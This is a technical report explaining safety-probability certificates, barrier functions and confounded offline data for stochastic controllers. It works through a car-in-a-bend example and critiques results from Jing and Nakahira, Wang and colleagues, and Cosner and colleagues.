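Hoshino and Nakahira aim to estimate the maximal value because it is less cautious. Finding it requires searching over policies as well as evaluating them. The search can exclude policies that use randomness or memory of earlier states, because *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) proves that the safest policy needs neither. Jing and Nakahira avoid the search by fixing the reference policy in advance.

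Even the maximal safety probability can be well below 1. Amin and colleagues computed a maximal probability of 0.991 for keeping a room between 70 and 80 °F, but 0.802 for keeping it between 74 and 76 °F, because the heater can't counteract the random temperature changes within such a narrow range.

With a hidden variable, "maximal" means the highest probability among policies that use only the observable state. A driver who could see the ice would brake on dry road and ease off on ice. With two steps left, this driver would stay on the road with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (0.30 + 0.60 × 0.98) = 0.9776. Not seeing the ice lowers the maximal probability to 0.9712.

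### Counting violations

Much research on safe reinforcement learning limits the expected total of a safety cost rather than the safety probability. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, this total is the expected number of violations. Suppose one policy has ten violations in 1% of episodes and none in the rest, while another has one violation in 10% of episodes and none in the rest. Both average 0.1 violations per episode, but their safety probabilities are 0.99 and 0.90, so only the first policy meets a tolerance of 0.05 on the probability of any violation.

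In the bend, the expected number of unsafe steps also differs from the probability of leaving the road. With two steps left under the reference policy, 6% of fast cars leave the road at the first step, and 7.32% have left by the second. If a car that leaves the road stays off it, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.06 + 0.0732 = 0.1332. This is nearly twice the probability of leaving, because a car that leaves at the first step counts twice.

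Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can meet a limit on total cost even if every trajectory contains a violation. But the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations, so keeping that number at or below δ ensures safety with probability at least 1 − δ. A policy can also be this safe without meeting the limit. For example, if δ is 0.05, a policy with ten violations in 1% of episodes and none in the rest is safe with probability 0.99, but its expected count of 0.1 breaks the limit. A designer who limits the expected count may therefore reject policies that meet the real requirement. Chen and colleagues prove that the best task performance under this limit is never higher than under a limit on the probability itself.

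The count remained popular partly because it suits the many training methods that improve a policy step by step along a gradient, the direction in which a small change helps most. A standard formula gives this gradient for expected sums such as the count. Chen and colleagues believe their earlier work was the first to give an explicit gradient for the safety probability. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have since built a training method that accepts a limit on either quantity, and used it to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone.

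### Measuring the worst margin

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for finding the states from which a controller can still avoid failure, also produces a "safety value function", but its values are not probabilities. It starts from a margin ℓ(x), such as the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative once the system has failed. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, define the value as the smallest margin the system will ever have if it follows the best possible policy. The corresponding recursion is

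$$V(x) = \min\big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u} V(x')\big\}.$$

A negative value means that the system will fail whatever the controller does. The formula assumes that each action leads to one predicted next state and takes a minimum over time, whereas the safety probability averages over random outcomes.

If an action has several possible outcomes, a worst-case version of this method uses the worst one, however unlikely. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a car on the road is 1 metre from the edge and a car that leaves the road ends up 3 metres beyond it. Braking hard and easing off then both have a worst-case value of −3 metres, although one puts 10% of cars off the road in a single step and the other 2%. But the margin does distinguish a car that always keeps 2 metres from the edge from one that always passes within 10 centimetres of it, even though both have a safety probability of 1.

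The two functions also need different tests. With a margin, the natural test is whether the value is at least zero. The same test would allow every action if applied to a safety probability, because probabilities are never negative.

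## A test for each action, built from the Q-function

Safety probabilities are never negative, so a useful test has to compare them with something other than zero. If the test compares them with the required level, allowing an action whenever Q^π(x, k, u) ≥ 1 − ε, risk can build up. Suppose a sharp swerve puts 5% of cars off the road and leaves the rest in the state they started from, while the reference policy never swerves and is perfectly safe. Swerving then has a Q-value of 0.95 at every step, because Q^π is the probability of staying safe if the reference policy takes over after the action. With a tolerance of 0.05, the controller may swerve repeatedly, and after ten swerves only about 60% of cars are still on the road. The same test can also reject every action. In the bend, with two steps left and a tolerance of 0.04, an action needs a Q-value of at least 0.96, but braking hard has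 only 0.90 and easing off has 0.9536.

Jing and Nakahira instead compare each action with the reference policy's average in the same state. Their certificate is

$$S(x,u,t) = Q^{\pi}(x,k,u) - \sum_{u'} \pi(u' \mid x,k)\,Q^{\pi}(x,k,u'), \qquad k = H-t,$$

and the controller may take action u if S(x, u, t) ≥ 0. The sum equals V^π(x, k), so the certificate is simply Q minus V. This text calls the difference the action's margin. Swerving has a margin of 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so the certificate rejects it the first time.

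For a fast car in the bend, the margins are:

| Steps left | V | Margin, brake hard | Margin, ease off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9268 | −0.0268 | +0.0268 |
| 1 | 0.94 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

The filter therefore replaces hard braking with easing off at both steps, which raises the probability that a fast car stays on the road from 0.9268 to 0.9712. The tolerance ε doesn't appear in the certificate. It matters only at the start of the trip, as the first theorem shows.

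### Why the expected safety value doesn't fall

The recursion for Q makes it the average of V over the possible next states. Substituting this into the certificate gives

$$S(x,u,t) = \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi}(\hat X_{t+1},k-1) \,\big|\, \hat X_t = x,\ U_t = u\big] - V^{\pi}(x,k).$$

An action passes the test exactly when the expected safety value after it is at least the current value. For a fast car that eases off with two steps left, the expected next value is 0.9536. The current value is 0.9268, so easing off passes.

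Evaluating this second form directly requires the deployment statistics, which the controller doesn't know. The first form requires only the Q-function, which methods for data with hidden causes can estimate.

Theorem 3.2 of the paper connects the one-step test to the objective, which requires that the reference policy could take over at any step t and keep the car safe to the end with probability at least 1 − ε. The theorem assumes that V^π(X₀, H) > 1 − ε and that the controller takes an action with a non-negative margin at every step. Let v_t be the average of V over the states that the frozen process may have reached by step t under the filtered policy. The proof is by induction, with a last step that returns to the real car:

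1. At the start, v₀ = V^π(X₀, H), which is above 1 − ε by assumption.
2. Suppose v_t ≥ 1 − ε. In every state the process may have reached, the expected next value is at least the present value. Averaging over those states gives v_{t+1} ≥ v_t ≥ 1 − ε. States outside the safe set cause no difficulty, because V and Q are both zero there and the margin is zero for every action.
3. The probability in the objective is at least v_t. The real car and the frozen process have the same chances up to the first violation. After a violation the frozen process contributes zero to the average, while a real car may return to the safe set and contribute something positive.

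### What the theorem assumes

The reference policy must already meet the tolerance at the start. In the bend with two steps left, its safety probability of 0.9268 is enough for a tolerance of 0.1 but not for 0.05. The filtered policy reaches 0.9712, which meets the stricter tolerance, but Theorem 3.2 doesn't establish this. A designer who needs the stricter tolerance can choose a safer reference policy, such as one that always eases off.

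This assumption limits what the filter is for. If the reference policy is deterministic and the designer also uses it to pursue the task, every planned action has a margin of exactly zero and the filter never intervenes. That is reasonable, because the theorem already assumes that this policy is safe enough. The filter can intervene only when the task policy differs from the reference policy, or when the reference policy chooses at random and some of its choices are worse than its average.

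The guarantee also holds only on average, so V can fall on an unlucky trip. Suppose V is 0.9 and an allowed action is equally likely to raise it to 1 or lower it to 0.8. If V falls, the certificate compares later actions with 0.8. It doesn't require the controller to bring the probability back to 0.9, even if an available action would do so.

Finally, the proof uses exact Q-values. Errors in Q can make the certificate accept an action whose true margin is negative.

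### An allowed action always exists

Theorem 3.4 guarantees that in every state and at every step before the last, at least one action has a non-negative margin, so the filter leaves the controller at least one action to take. The action with the highest Q-value scores at least as well as the reference policy's average, so its margin is zero or more. The guarantee holds even without a single best action, because the Q-values can't all be below their own average.

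The theorem requires no assumption about how strong the brakes are or how large the disturbances are. It holds even in irrecoverable states, where all the Q-values may be close to zero. The filter can still choose an action in these states, but the action may do little to prevent an accident.

Among the allowed actions, the controller takes the one closest to its plan:

$$\min_{u}\; J(u^{\text{plan}},u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(x,u,t) \ge 0,$$

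where J is a penalty for departing from the planned action. Take five pedal commands from −3, the hardest braking, to +1, mild acceleration, and a reference policy that picks each equally often. Suppose the margins are:

| Command | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

If the planned command is +1, the filter chooses −1. Harder braking would be safer but would depart further from the plan. If there are only a few commands, the controller can make this choice by checking each one.

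The margins in this table add up to zero because margins always average to zero when weighted by how often the reference policy takes each action. So the certificate rejects at least one of the reference policy's possible actions unless all of them are equally safe. It does so even if their safety probabilities are 0.99999 and 0.99998, a difference that few designers would care about.

### The margin as an advantage

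In reinforcement learning, the difference between Q and V is called the advantage of an action. It measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's usual behaviour. Applied to safety, the advantage gives a stronger result than Theorem 3.2. The derivation below is this report's own, not from Jing and Nakahira's paper, but its general form is known in reinforcement learning as the performance difference lemma.

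Each margin is the expected change in V over one step. If we add the margins along a trip of the frozen process, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the expected last value minus the first. The last value is 1 if the car stayed safe throughout and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability that the whole trip is safe. For a filtered policy π̂ this gives

$$P^{\hat\pi}(X_0,\dots,X_H \in C \mid X_0) = V^{\pi}(X_0,H) + \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}^{\hat\pi}\big[S(\hat X_t,U_t,t)\big].$$

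In the bend, easing off gains 0.0268 at the first step. The car is still fast at the second step with probability 0.44, and in that case easing off gains another 0.04. The total is 0.9268 + 0.0268 + 0.44 × 0.04 = 0.9712, which agrees with the direct calculation.

If no margin is negative, the filtered policy is at least as safe over the whole trip as the reference policy. Jing and Nakahira's stated objective alone doesn't imply this.

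*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) had already used advantages to decide when to override a learning system, in order to keep a robot safe during training. Its Q-function measures danger instead of safety. When a proposed action is more dangerous than the backup policy's choice by too large a margin, the backup policy takes over. The training algorithm treats the intervention as the end of the episode and adds a penalty of −1 to discourage such actions.

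Wagener and colleagues prove that the trained policy, running without the intervention, is about as safe as the backup policy. Its chance of failure exceeds the backup policy's by at most the amount by which training falls short of the best policy for the penalised problem. This safety may reduce performance somewhat. With a discount factor of 0.99, total reward can range from 0 to 100. If the intervention rule would override a better policy in 5% of cases, the bound allows a loss of up to 10, plus the training shortfall.

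Wagener and colleagues discount the future, so their safety requirement is a weighted average over trips of different lengths. They also assume the full state is observed. Jing and Nakahira use a fixed horizon and average over a hidden variable. Their filter picks the allowed action closest to the planned one instead of switching to a backup policy.

The "safety critic" of Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) also represents safety with a Q-function. According to Jing and Nakahira, that approach must assume that some action can bring the system back to safety. Their own test doesn't need this assumption because it requires only an action at least as good as the reference policy's average.

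### Using up spare safety

A reference policy may be safer than it needs to be. In the bend, with a tolerance of 0.1 and two steps left, its safety probability exceeds the required 0.90 by 0.0268. The certificate never lets the controller use this margin. It rejects hard braking, even though braking would leave the whole-trip safety probability at exactly 0.90.

The identity above suggests a less restrictive test, which is again this text's own deduction. Before the trip, the designer sets an allowance b_t ≥ 0 for each step, such that

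$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} b_t \le V^{\pi}(X_0,H) - (1-\varepsilon).$$

The controller may then take any action with S(x, u, t) ≥ −b_t. The margins can lower the whole-trip probability by at most the sum of the allowances, so it stays at least 1 − ε. At least one action is always allowed, because the best action has a non-negative margin.

The way the designer divides the allowance affects whether the controller may brake hard. If all 0.0268 goes to the first step of the bend, the controller may brake hard there, but if each step gets half, it may not brake hard at either.

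A running balance is more flexible. The controller starts with a balance of 0.0268, adds the margin of each action it takes, and rejects any action that would make the balance negative. Easing off at the first step raises the balance to 0.0536. If the car is still fast, braking hard lowers the balance by 0.04, which is now allowed because the balance stays above zero. The whole trip is then safe with probability 0.936. The margins on every trip sum to at least −0.0268, so the average of these sums over all trips is also at least −0.0268.

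The balance must count only expected changes in V. If it also counted good luck, a car that happened to slow down would be credited with the rise in V and could take new risks, but a car that had already left the road could not make up for those risks.

### Letting the probability fall towards the threshold

The earlier work on probabilistic invariance does let a controller use spare safety. Wang and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, require the expected rate of change of the safety probability Ψ to be at least −α(Ψ − (1 − ε)), where α is an increasing function. If α multiplies its input by a fraction η, the condition over a step of one time unit is

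$$\mathbb{E}[\Psi_{\text{next}}] \ge \Psi - \eta\,\big(\Psi-(1-\varepsilon)\big).$$

The expected safety probability may fall in one step by at most a fraction η of the slack, which is the amount by which the current probability exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and η = 0.2, a probability of 0.99 may fall to 0.972 on average. A probability below the threshold must rise on average, for example from 0.8 to at least 0.82. If this condition holds in every state the system may reach, the average slack shrinks by at most a fraction η at each step and never becomes negative.

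When the safety probability is low, Jing and Nakahira's certificate uses that low value as the new standard for comparison, while the rule of Wang and colleagues requires an improvement. Requiring an improvement is better when the controller can achieve it, but sometimes no action is good enough. If the probability is 0.5 and the best available action raises it to 0.55, the rule has no solution, because it requires 0.58. Once a car has left the safe set for good, its probability is zero and no action can raise it.

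In the original version of the theory, Wang and colleagues put no limit on the size of an action and state that a solution exists wherever the action affects the safety probability. In the work on occluded intersections, Wang and colleagues assume at the start that a solution exists and suggest relaxing ε or α if the controller later has trouble.

If no action satisfies the condition on some trips, the average safety probability can fall below the threshold. Suppose 92% of trips have reached a probability of 1 and the other 8% have failed, which gives an average of 0.92. With the same threshold and fraction, the rule lets the probability on the successful trips fall to 0.98 and then to 0.964. The failed trips stay at zero, so after two steps the average is 0.887, below the threshold of 0.9. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the condition holds on every trip. But a controller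 that applies the rule only where it can may miss its target. Jing and Nakahira's certificate avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a later recovery.

The rule of Wang and colleagues does have a computational advantage. In the systems they study, the action enters the equations of motion linearly, so the rule is a linear constraint on the action. A controller can then find the nearest allowed action with standard quadratic programming, even when actions are continuous. The rule requires the safety probability and its derivatives, which a designer can compute in advance.

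### How probabilistic invariance performed in simulation

Wang and colleagues (2024) compared their rule with three tests based on a barrier function, which measures distance from the edge of the safe set. The first test limits how fast the barrier value may fall on average. The second requires the barrier condition to hold with probability 0.9 at each instant. The third limits the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes.

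The system was a single number that had to stay at 1 or above. It started at 3, noise disturbed it constantly, and the task controller pushed it towards unsafe values. Each controller took the riskiest action that its test allowed. The tolerance was 0.1 over a horizon of 10, and the new controller estimated each safety probability from 10,000 simulated paths. Over 100 runs, the new controller kept the expected safety probability near 0.9. The probability dropped under the other three controllers. Of those, the one using the value-at-risk test did best and the one using the test on averages did worst.

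This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the score was the quantity that its rule controls. The barrier tests also had settings that could have been adjusted to make them more cautious.

In a second system, once the number fell to 1.5, which was still safe, the controller lost all influence and the system drifted into the unsafe region. The new rule kept the expected safety probability near 0.8 over 50 runs, while under the barrier tests it ended at zero. The barrier function measured only the distance to 1, so the tests did not detect the loss of control at 1.5. A designer who knew about it could have moved the barrier to 1.5, but the safety probability reflects the loss of control without this adjustment.

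Even so, 0.8 is below the 0.9 that the listed tolerance implies. This may be because trips caught in the trap can't recover, while the remaining trips keep using up their slack, as in the example with 92% and 8%.

The simulations of a car approaching an occluded crossing were more realistic. Wang and colleagues ran 50 trials for each controller and starting position, with a fraction of 0.2. The table gives the share of safe trials and the travel time for their controller, for one that braked whenever it estimated any risk, and for a plain speed controller that ignored hidden pedestrians:

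| Start | Required safety | Probabilistic rule | Braking at any risk | Speed control only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 m away, 2 m/s | 0.90 | 0.98, 26.9 s | 1.00, 55.5 s | 1.00, 32.7 s |
| 120 m away, 6 m/s | 0.95 | 0.98, 23.5 s | 0.98, 31.4 s | 0.74, 9.3 s |
| 60 m away, 2 m/s | 0.90 | 1.00, 11.2 s | 0.98, 22.6 s | 0.90, 14.9 s |

The rule met its target in all three cases and took about half to three-quarters as long as braking whenever there was any risk. The middle row gives the clearest evidence that the rule prevents collisions. In the first row, the speed controller had no collisions, which was slightly better than the rule. A result of 0.98 over 50 trials means one collision. A controller that was safe only 92% of the time would have at most one collision in about one out of twelve such experiments, so the trials can't confirm a safety level of 0.95.

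The algorithm also departs slightly from the theory. It keeps the planned action whenever the current safety probability is above the threshold, without checking how far that action would lower the probability. Each step lasts only 0.05 seconds, so the probability has little time to fall before the next check.

### Tests on the state itself

Barrier-function tests need no safety probability, only a function h that is non-negative on the safe set. With random disturbances, the usual test concerns the average of h after one step. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, study the condition

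$$\mathbb{E}[h(X_{t+1}) \mid X_t] \ge \alpha\,h(X_t) + \delta,$$

with α between 0 and 1. If δ = 0 and h never exceeds M, the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps is at most

$$1 - \frac{h(X_0)}{M}\,\alpha^{K}.$$

This bound weakens as the horizon grows. If the system starts at the maximum of h and α = 0.99, the bound is about 0.10 for 10 steps and 0.63 for 100. The true risk may be much lower, but the one-step condition isn't enough to prove that.

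The proof relies on Ville's inequality. If a non-negative quantity never rises in expectation, the chance that it ever exceeds a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. Cosner and colleagues have to rescale h to obtain such a quantity, and the rescaling produces the factor α^K.

Under Jing and Nakahira's certificate, 1 − V never rises in expectation along the frozen process, and it equals 1 once a violation has occurred. By the same inequality, the chance of any violation is therefore at most 1 − V^π(X₀, H). The horizon affects this bound only through V^π(X₀, H), which usually falls as H grows. The advantage of using V is that the certificate relies on the exact risk of the reference policy, while the barrier test relies on a general bound. But the designer has to compute or learn V for every state and number of steps left, whereas h can be as simple as the distance to the edge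 of the road.

The expected value of h can also rank actions badly. In the bend, let h be 1 for a slow car, 0.5 for a fast one and −1 for one off the road. Braking hard gives an expected value of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and easing off gives 0.54 + 0.22 − 0.02 = 0.74. Braking hard scores higher, although it is five times as likely as easing off to put the car off the road at that step.

The bound can even exceed 1, in which case it guarantees nothing, because no probability is higher than 1. Jing and Nakahira compare their method with this barrier test in a driving simulation, using α = 0.01 and δ = −0.5, and state that these settings guarantee their objective with a tolerance of 0.2. But the bound of Cosner and colleagues takes another form when δ is negative, and with these numbers it comes to about 1.5. The barrier test's failure in that simulation therefore can't be attributed to the data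 alone.

More information about the disturbances gives tighter bounds. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) bound the risk using the variance of h over one step and the chance of an unusually large drop. Suppose h starts at 1 and doesn't fall on average, its one-step standard deviation is 0.1, and drops of more than 0.5 below its expected value are negligibly rare. Their formula gives a risk of at most about 0.10 over 10 steps and 0.65 over 100. It adds the chance of a large drop once per step, so that term grows in proportion to the horizon. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) instead build the required probability into the barrier condition. Their controllers guarantee that probability over a finite number of steps, and they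 tested the approach on a four-legged robot.

### Can a barrier function make safety certain?

For continuous-time systems, some researchers hoped to do without a tolerance. Andrew Clark's *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) requires the expected rate of change of h to be at least −h, and states that a system that always meets this condition stays safe with probability 1.

A simple case shows why this fails. Let the state x be a single number that has to stay at zero or above, and let h(x) = x. Suppose x is pulled towards zero at a rate equal to its own size, while noise of constant strength pushes it up and down. The expected rate of change of h is −h, so the condition holds everywhere. But the noise is just as strong near zero, where the pull is weak, so the noise eventually carries x below zero.

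Clark co-wrote the correction, *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023), which gives a counterexample and explains the flaw in the proof. The paper also shows that a different kind of function, the reciprocal barrier function, does ensure safety with probability 1. This function grows without limit as the state approaches the edge of the safe set, as 1/h does. The paper uses it to derive a stricter condition on h that gives the same guarantee.

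This may require more force than is available. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) notes that control inputs need to be unbounded at the edge of the safe set, but a car's brakes, for example, have limited force. According to So and colleagues, the outcome depends on how quickly the controlled push grows relative to the noise near the edge. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, also give conditions that guarantee safety, and add a version that calculates a probability of staying safe.

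Cosner and colleagues point out that if a controller acts only at separate time steps and disturbances can be arbitrarily large, the system will eventually leave any bounded safe set with probability 1, because some disturbance will be big enough to push it out in a single step.

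## Why recorded driving data can overstate safety

The Q-values in the bend example came from known chances for each action. Nobody knows these chances for a real road, so engineers usually estimate them from logs of human driving. The obvious estimate is the fraction of times the car stayed safe when a driver in a given state took a given action. This estimate can be badly wrong, even with perfect sensors and millions of trips, if the drivers reacted to something the log doesn't contain.

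Suppose drivers approaching the bend can see whether the road is icy. Most of them brake hard on a dry road and ease off on ice. The car's computer records the speed, the pedals and what happened next, but not the ice. Hard braking then looks very safe in the log, largely because drivers seldom did it on ice. A controller that relies on this log and brakes hard in every bend will also brake hard on ice, so it will leave the road more often than the drivers who braked hard did.

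Statisticians call this distortion confounding. It arises when a hidden variable influences both the recorded action and its outcome. Here the ice influenced which pedal the driver used and whether the car stayed on the road. If the drivers had been unable to see the ice, they would have braked hard equally often on both surfaces, and the count from their log would have been right.

### Two ways to average over the grip

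The log mixes dry and icy cases in proportions that depend on what the drivers chose to do. Let $\pi^b(u \mid x,w)$ be the probability that a recorded driver takes action u in observable state x when the hidden variable is w. Among the logged cases with state x and action u, Bayes' rule gives the share that had hidden value w:

$$P(w \mid x,u) = \frac{P(w \mid x)\,\pi^b(u \mid x,w)}{\sum_{w'} P(w' \mid x)\,\pi^b(u \mid x,w')}.$$

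Weighting the outcomes by these shares gives the recorded statistics, which Jing and Nakahira call "offline":

$$P_{\text{rec}}(x' \mid x,u) = \frac{\sum_w P(w \mid x)\,\pi^b(u \mid x,w)\,P(x' \mid x,u,w)}{\sum_w P(w \mid x)\,\pi^b(u \mid x,w)}.$$

The deployment statistics, $P_{\text{dep}}$, weight the same outcomes by P(w | x) alone, as the averages in the bend's first table did. The factor P(x′ | x, u, w), which describes the car's physics, is the same in the logged and deployment statistics. Jing and Nakahira call the difference a "spurious" shift because tyres and ice behave as they did when the log was made, and only the way actions are chosen has changed.

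In the bend, let drivers brake hard with probability 0.9 on a dry road and 0.1 on ice, and ease off otherwise. Of 1,000 fast cars, 800 meet a dry road and 200 meet ice. On average, the log then contains these cases:

| Action | Dry cases | Icy cases | Left the road | Recorded safety | Safety in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 720 | 20 | 10 | 730/740 = 0.986 | 0.90 |
| Ease off | 80 | 180 | 18 | 242/260 = 0.931 | 0.98 |

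Braking looks safer than easing off in the log, even though easing off is equally safe on a dry road and much safer on ice. This happens because drivers eased off mostly on ice, and it is an example of Simpson's paradox.

A controller that only copies how often the drivers took each action would be less safe than they were. In the log, the drivers braked hard in 74% of bends and eased off in 26%, and 28 of the 1,000 cars left the road. A controller that took the two actions at the same rates, but without seeing the ice, would put about 79 off the road. The drivers were safer because they chose each action to suit the surface.

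Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process*, explain the problem as the difference between observing an action and setting it. A driver's hard braking is evidence that the road was dry, but hard braking by a controller that can't see the road is not. The usual notation for setting the action is P(x′ | x, do(u)), where "do" means that something outside the driver's normal decision process fixed the action.

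Jing and Nakahira give a small example in which the gap is wider. A system has one safe state and one unsafe state, and in the safe state the hidden variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Action 1 is always safe when the hidden variable is 0, but safe with probability only 0.1 when it is 1. The recorded operator takes action 1 half the time when the hidden variable is 0 and never when it is 1. Every recorded use of action 1 was therefore safe, giving it a recorded safety of 1.0, but its safety in deployment is 0.55. The other action has a recorded safety of 0.967 and a true safety of 0.95, so ranking the actions by recorded safety gives the wrong order here too, and even a designer who accepted only actions with no recorded failures would choose the worse one.

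### A certificate built on the log

Since the certificate compares actions with one another, a reversal like this does more damage than an error that shifts every action equally. Suppose a designer takes the recorded statistics as the car's true behaviour and works out V and Q with the same recursions as before. The reference policy again chooses each action half the time. After easing off, a fast car in the log becomes slow with probability 0.392, stays fast with probability 0.538 and leaves the road with probability 0.069. The margins, Q minus V, come out as follows:

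| Steps left | Brake hard, from the log | Ease off, from the log | Brake hard, true | Ease off, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.039 | −0.039 | −0.027 | +0.027 |
| 1 | +0.028 | −0.028 | −0.040 | +0.040 |

Every sign is wrong, so the filter forbids easing off and makes a fast car brake hard.

With two steps left and a tolerance of 0.08, this filter lowers a fast car's probability of staying on the road below the required 0.92. The reference policy alone achieves 0.927. The estimate from the log is 0.947, so the designer correctly concludes that the starting condition holds. The filter then replaces every planned easing-off with hard braking, and the probability drops to 0.90. With the true margins, it would have risen to 0.971.

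The designer could not tell from the certificate that the recorded data overstate safety. The certificate's theorems still hold, but only for a car whose transitions match the log. The filtered car's 0.986 probability of staying on the road is calculated from that log. The designer would discover the error only when real cars left the road more often than predicted.

### More records of the same kind

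A larger log makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the true value. With 10,000 recorded cases of hard braking, a 95% confidence interval for the probability that hard braking is safe would run from about 0.984 to 0.989, even though the true probability is 0.90, about 75 standard errors below the estimate.

Shi and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulated example with a hidden cause. They applied double reinforcement learning, an established method for evaluating a policy from logged data that assumes there are no hidden causes. Its bias and mean squared error did not shrink towards zero as they added trajectories. Their own estimator, which uses an additional measured variable, converged to the right answer.

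The log lacks the outcomes of actions that drivers didn't take. Drivers eased off in 26% of bends, and about 69% of those were icy. Had they braked hard there, they would have stayed on the road with probability 0.65. Together with the recorded cases, this gives the true average:

$$0.74 \times 0.986 + 0.26 \times 0.654 = 0.90.$$

The log contains every number in this sum except 0.654, and a longer log wouldn't contain it either. Without further assumptions, the missing number could be anything from 0 to 1, so the safety of hard braking could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.99.

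A statistical test on the log can't detect the problem either, because a bend where grip never matters could produce logs with exactly the same statistics as the icy one. Suppose that in this second bend, hard braking puts 1.4% of cars off the road on any surface and easing off puts 6.9% off. Drivers choose between them at random, braking hard 74% of the time, and the other chances match the recorded ones. Whole trips would look alike too, because the grip in the icy bend takes a fresh value at each step. In the second bend, the recorded figures are correct and hard braking really is the better choice. Engineers often check a model against trips held back from training, and the model built on the log would pass that check in both bends.

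To tell the two apart, a designer needs something from outside the log, such as a record of the ice, an experiment that sets the brakes regardless of the surface, or knowledge of how the action produces its effect.

### When the log makes an action look too dangerous

The error in the bend has opposite signs for the two actions. Subtracting the deployment statistics from the recorded ones gives a general rule. For the probability of being safe at the next step,

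$$P_{\text{rec}}(\text{safe} \mid x,u) - P_{\text{dep}}(\text{safe} \mid x,u) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_w\big(\pi^b(u \mid x,w),\,P(\text{safe} \mid x,u,w)\big)}{\sum_w P(w \mid x)\,\pi^b(u \mid x,w)}.$$

The covariance is positive if drivers take the action more often where it is safer, and negative if they take it more often where it is more dangerous. For hard braking, the covariance is 0.064, and dividing by the action's frequency of 0.74 gives an overstatement of 0.086. For easing off, the covariance is −0.0128, and dividing by 0.26 gives an understatement of 0.049.

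A log therefore makes a maneuver look safer than it is when drivers reserve that maneuver for good conditions. Overtaking on a country road is probably an example, since most drivers do it only when they can see far enough ahead. Emergency braking is likely to look more dangerous than it is. Drivers use it when a crash is already close, so many recorded cases end in a crash even though braking was usually the best thing to do.

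The error also grows as the denominator shrinks, so a small covariance can produce a large error if drivers take an action rarely and only in ideal conditions. When a filter chooses between common and rare manoeuvres, the records of the rare ones may be the most misleading.

Sometimes the log overstates the safety of every action. In Jing and Nakahira's two-state example, each action works better under a different value of the hidden variable, and the operator tends to use each where it works better, so both records look too good. By contrast, ice in the bend makes both actions more dangerous, so the action drivers use on ice gets the poor record.

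The error disappears if the recorded choices don't depend on the hidden variable once we know the observable state. For example, if drivers judge the risk of ice only from the outside temperature, and the log includes that temperature, comparing cases at the same temperature removes the error. Logs from an automated controller with the same sensors as the new one avoid the error for a similar reason, as long as people don't intervene. If test drivers take over when the road looks icy, the error returns.

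Shi and colleagues found this mixture of automatic and human decisions in data from a ride-hailing company. The company's platform decides which customers to invite into a discount programme, but staff step in to discourage ride requests during a thunderstorm, or when a concert or sports match leaves too few drivers in an area. The data don't include the weather or the events. If many rides without a discount were taken when people badly needed a car anyway, a simple comparison would make the discount look less effective than it is.

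### The driving simulation

Jing and Nakahira tested their certificate in a driving simulation in which the recorded drivers could see how slippery the road was. The state consists of the car's position on a straight road and its speed, both whole numbers. At each step, the position increases by the speed, and the controller picks a whole-number command from −3 to +1. A random error changes the command by up to 1 in either direction, the slipperiness weakens it, and a further disturbance changes the speed by up to 2 in either direction. The speed limit is 3 on the first four positions of every ten and 5 on the other six. Each trip starts at rest and lasts ten steps. The tolerance is 0.2.

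The recorded drivers brake harder when the road is slippery and they are near or over the limit. In most of these situations, they choose the command −3 with probability 50%, −2 with probability 40% and +1 with probability 1%. When the road is at its most slippery, they choose −3 with probability 90% once the car is within 1 of the limit. In all other situations, they choose all five commands equally often.

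Two controllers then drove the car, each choosing the strongest acceleration that its safety test allowed. One used the certificate with its random reference policy, and the other used the barrier test of Cosner and colleagues, with expected values calculated from the recorded statistics. Jing and Nakahira ran 100 simulations of 100 trips for each controller, enough to keep the sampling error of an overall probability below one percentage point.

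Based on plots of the safety probability at each step and the handover probability, the paper reports that the certificate met the objective of 0.8. The controller that used the barrier test did not meet it, even though all of its actions passed the test.

The claim about the objective needs correcting. If the handover happens at the first step, the reference policy drives the whole trip, and its safety probability is about 0.74 under the distributions in the paper's appendix. So the first of the eleven inequalities fails for both controllers, and the starting condition of Theorem 3.2 doesn't hold. The certificate can still raise the handover probability above 0.8 at later steps by rejecting the reference policy's worse choices, but the theorem guarantees only that this probability won't fall below 0.74.

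A more cautious reference policy would have satisfied the condition. Always braking as hard as possible, for example, would satisfy it easily because the car would hardly move. But the certificate would then compare every action with hard braking and allow the car to do little else. Jing and Nakahira don't report how far the cars travelled, so it isn't clear how much their controller limited the car's progress to keep it safe.

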